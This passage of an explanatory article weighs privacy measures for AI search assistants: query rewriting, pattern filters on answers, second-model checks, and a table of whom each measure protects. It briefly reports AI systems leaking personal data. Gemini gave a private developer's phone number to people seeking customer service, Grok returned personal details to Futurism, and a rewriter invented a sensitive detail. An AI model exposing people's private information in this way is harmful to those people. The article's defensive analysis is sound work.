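| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 59.8% | 4.2% | 71.0% |

The trained rewriter did well on both kinds of question, but it lost 40% of the needed facts in the general ones. The final answers were less affected, partly because the device still had the original question. On medical questions, a local 7-billion-parameter model got 47.3% right alone and 62.0% with the rewriter and remote help. Sending the full question to the remote model gave 79.5%.

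The 8.0% probably understates the leaks. When GPT-4o mini judged the rewritten questions, it found at least one kind of leak in 68.4% of those from the trained rewriter and 86.2% of those from Presidio. Many of these leaks were combinations of details that could together identify someone, which a search for individual facts would miss. In 6.6% of its questions, the trained rewriter also added a sensitive detail that the user had never mentioned, such as a pet Chihuahua for a child with a heart problem.

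This method protects users, and the friends and relatives they mention, from the remote company. It doesn't alter the web pages that a search returns, but a narrower query might return fewer personal details. A search for "Mill Street dental practice Saturday hours" should find less about the dentist's private life than a search for the dentist's name. Researchers could easily test this, but none appear to have.

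### Filtering the answer

The finished answer is the last place to catch a personal detail. A pattern filter searches it for text with a recognizable form, such as a ten-digit US phone number or a house number followed by a street name and a ZIP code. The filter is fast and works the same way whether an address came from a web page, a memory or the training data.

A filter can't tell the practice's phone number from the dentist's home number by its form, and the patient needs the practice's number to book. The filter could instead compare each number with those on the practice's website and delete any that aren't there. The same check might have caught the number of the software developer in Israel before Gemini gave it to people looking for customer service. A blanket ban on phone numbers would also go further than many people want. Novak points out that looking someone up in a phone book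 used to be normal.

A list of forbidden words would miss some mentions of a divorce, because the answer might call the dentist "divorced", "separated since 2023" or "now a single parent". The list would also interfere with answers to people looking for a divorce lawyer. Legal names are hard to filter because software that recognizes names would flag both Siri Dahl's stage name and her legal name. Deleting both would have left the viewer without an answer, and allowing both would have revealed her legal name.

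Huang and colleagues applied Presidio, which combines pattern matching with name recognition, to questions rather than answers. It still left an unnecessary fact in nine out of ten general questions, because it detects types of information regardless of whether the task requires them. For example, it left diagnoses in place.

A second model could read the question and the answer together and delete personal details that the question doesn't call for, such as a dentist's divorce, however they are worded. But the user would have to wait for the check, and the second model might delete a relevant detail, such as a roofer's criminal conviction, just as readily.

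### Whom each measure protects

| Measure | Who benefits | When a needed fact and a surplus fact appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking people-search sites | People described on those sites | Blocks both or neither |
| Removal from Google | The person who makes the request | Google may refuse, or hide the page only from searches for the name |
| Recall rule for memory | Mainly the user | Passes or withholds both |
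| Memories grouped by topic | Mainly the user | Leaves both in view |
| Query rewriting | The user and people the user mentions | Can separate them in a question, but doesn't change web pages |
| Pattern filter on the answer | Anyone whose number or address appears | Can remove a number or an address, but misses a divorce |
| Second model checking the answer | Anyone the answer describes | Could separate them, but untested on search answers |

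The recall rule and query rewriting have the best evidence, but they mostly protect the user. Blocking people-search sites is the easiest way to protect the dentist, and it would help most against answers like those Grok gave Futurism. It would not help when a newspaper profile gives both the dentist's opening hours and the children's school.

For a page like that, a developer could combine ideas from HEAMS and *Need to Know* and put a filter between the retrieved page and the model that writes the answer. Anthropic's web fetch tool could already include such a filter, because it can run code to keep only the relevant parts of a page. The filter could use a birthplace or an old address to check that the page is about the right dentist, then pass on only the hours and the booking rule. It would need to keep what the user needs as well as what they asked for, or it would remove the roofer's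 fraud conviction before the page reached the homeowner's assistant.
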